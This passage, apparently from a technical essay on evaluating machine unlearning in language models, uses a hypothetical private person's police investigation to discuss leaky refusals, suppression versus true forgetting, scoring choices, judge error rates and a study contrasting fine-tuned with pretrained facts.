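A model that had never read about Varga would probably guess at Q1, and because Q1 is a yes-or-no question, some of its guesses would be "yes". The evaluator therefore can't treat every "yes" as a leak or every "no" as a success, and would have to ask the same question about chemists whom nobody investigated and check whether "yes" comes up more often for Varga. The reference standard accepts an occasional wrong guess. For Varga, though, a stranger who reads "yes" has learned what she wanted hidden, whether the model knew it or guessed.

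A refusal can also expose her. If the model answers "no" when asked whether police investigated her colleagues but declines to answer the same question about her, a user can infer that there is something to discuss. The developer could prevent this by having the model refuse all questions about police investigations of private individuals, but this would cause some over-forgetting.

A model can avoid both problems by saying it doesn't know, as long as it also says this about other obscure people, but this answer can hide knowledge the model still has. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether the information is gone if a model always abstains when asked about a person. Their truth ratio partly addresses this because it uses the probabilities of possible answers rather than the reply the model gives. They call it an "illusion of forgetting" when a model starts to answer incorrectly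 but still assigns the forgotten answer the same probability as before.

The exact wording of the reply also matters. To find a natural one, Peleg and colleagues asked each model about things it could not know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular morning, and adopted its usual response. Llama's response was that it could not verify the information, which is professed ignorance, while Mistral's was that it could not assist, which is a refusal. They also added "Unfortunately," to the start. Without that word, 48% of the Challenger facts were recoverable from the Llama model after further training on the retain questions, compared with 16% with it. One word is unlikely to have made the model forget more thoroughly, so it seems to have suppressed the facts instead.

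Gibberish and invented answers can both count as forgetting. After Peleg and colleagues altered the small Mistral model with gradient difference, it revealed just 6% of SUITE's facts, but 94% of its replies to questions about what it was meant to forget were gibberish. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the original model correctly named Rain Newton-Smith as the new head of the CBI, a British business group, but the altered model named Tony Danker. A forgetting score counts that as a success, although the user has received a false statement about two real people. Evaluators should count clear non-answers, invented answers and gibberish separately.

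### Averages and worst cases

SUITE's rule, which counts a fact as revealed if any wording brings it out, can give a very different result from an average over wordings. Take two models that should have forgotten ten facts, each tested in ten wordings:

| Model | What it reveals | Average over wordings | Facts revealed by at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every fact, under one wording each | 10% | 100% |
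| B | One fact, under all ten wordings | 10% | 10% |

The averages are identical, but a patient user can get every fact from model A and only one from model B. SUITE averages only its retention results, which is reasonable because a user who gets no answer to a harmless question can often rephrase it. But neither figure should reassure Varga much if the one fact that model B reveals is hers. Evaluators should therefore list the result for each fact when they report on a single person's request.

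Worst-case scoring has a cost of its own, because it accumulates the judge's mistakes. SUITE tests each fact in about 45 wordings. If the judge wrongly reported a leak in 1% of replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report for a fully forgotten fact would be

$$1 - 0.99^{45} \approx 36\%$$

The average would rise by only one percentage point. Some models in SUITE revealed none of the 25 Challenger facts, so the judge must have made false reports much less often than this, at least on those models' replies. If the judge is less reliable, a person should read each reply that decides a worst-case verdict.

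### Facts added by fine-tuning

Many of these tests teach a model invented facts and then make it forget them. Chew, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) tested in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* whether such results also hold for facts that a model learned in its original training. They compared real faces with matched invented people, and real landmarks with matched invented ones, in two models that process images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They taught the models the invented material by fine-tuning and then applied NPO with the same settings throughout.

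Performance on the invented material collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real faces and landmarks declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

Chew and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's parameters before fine-tuning and $\Delta$ the change that fine-tuning made. Subtracting $\Delta$ restores $\theta_0$, which never held the invented facts, at no cost to anything the original model knew. A fact from the original training has no such earlier point to return to. Suppose the model's score on it has to fall by $\gamma$, and that moving the parameters by one unit changes this score by at most $K$. The parameters must then move by at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that movement harms other knowledge by at least $\mu/2$ times the square of the distance,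 and that any offsetting improvement is at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit. The loss of other knowledge is then at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive whenever $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$.

The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half assumes much of its conclusion, because using the squared penalty amounts to assuming that the target is entangled with other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. The experiments are better evidence, but both the teaching and the unlearning changed only a small set of added parameters, which may make invented facts unusually easy to remove.

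After RMU, the Qwen model's accuracy on single-choice questions that showed a picture of the target fell from 89% to 2.5%. On questions that named the target in words, it fell only from 86% to 84%. The model could no longer connect the picture with what it knew, but it still had the knowledge. Whether this counts as forgetting depends on whether the request covered pictures, words or both. A score of 2.5% is well below what guessing would normally achieve, so it suggests suppression or broken output rather than ignorance.

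Evaluators can afford to build a retrained reference model only for facts added by fine-tuning, which are the easiest to remove. The police investigation of Varga would be a fact from the original training, and retraining a large model without it would cost too much. An evaluator would have to rely instead on labelled questions that the original model could answer, including some, like Q3, whose labels careful readers dispute.
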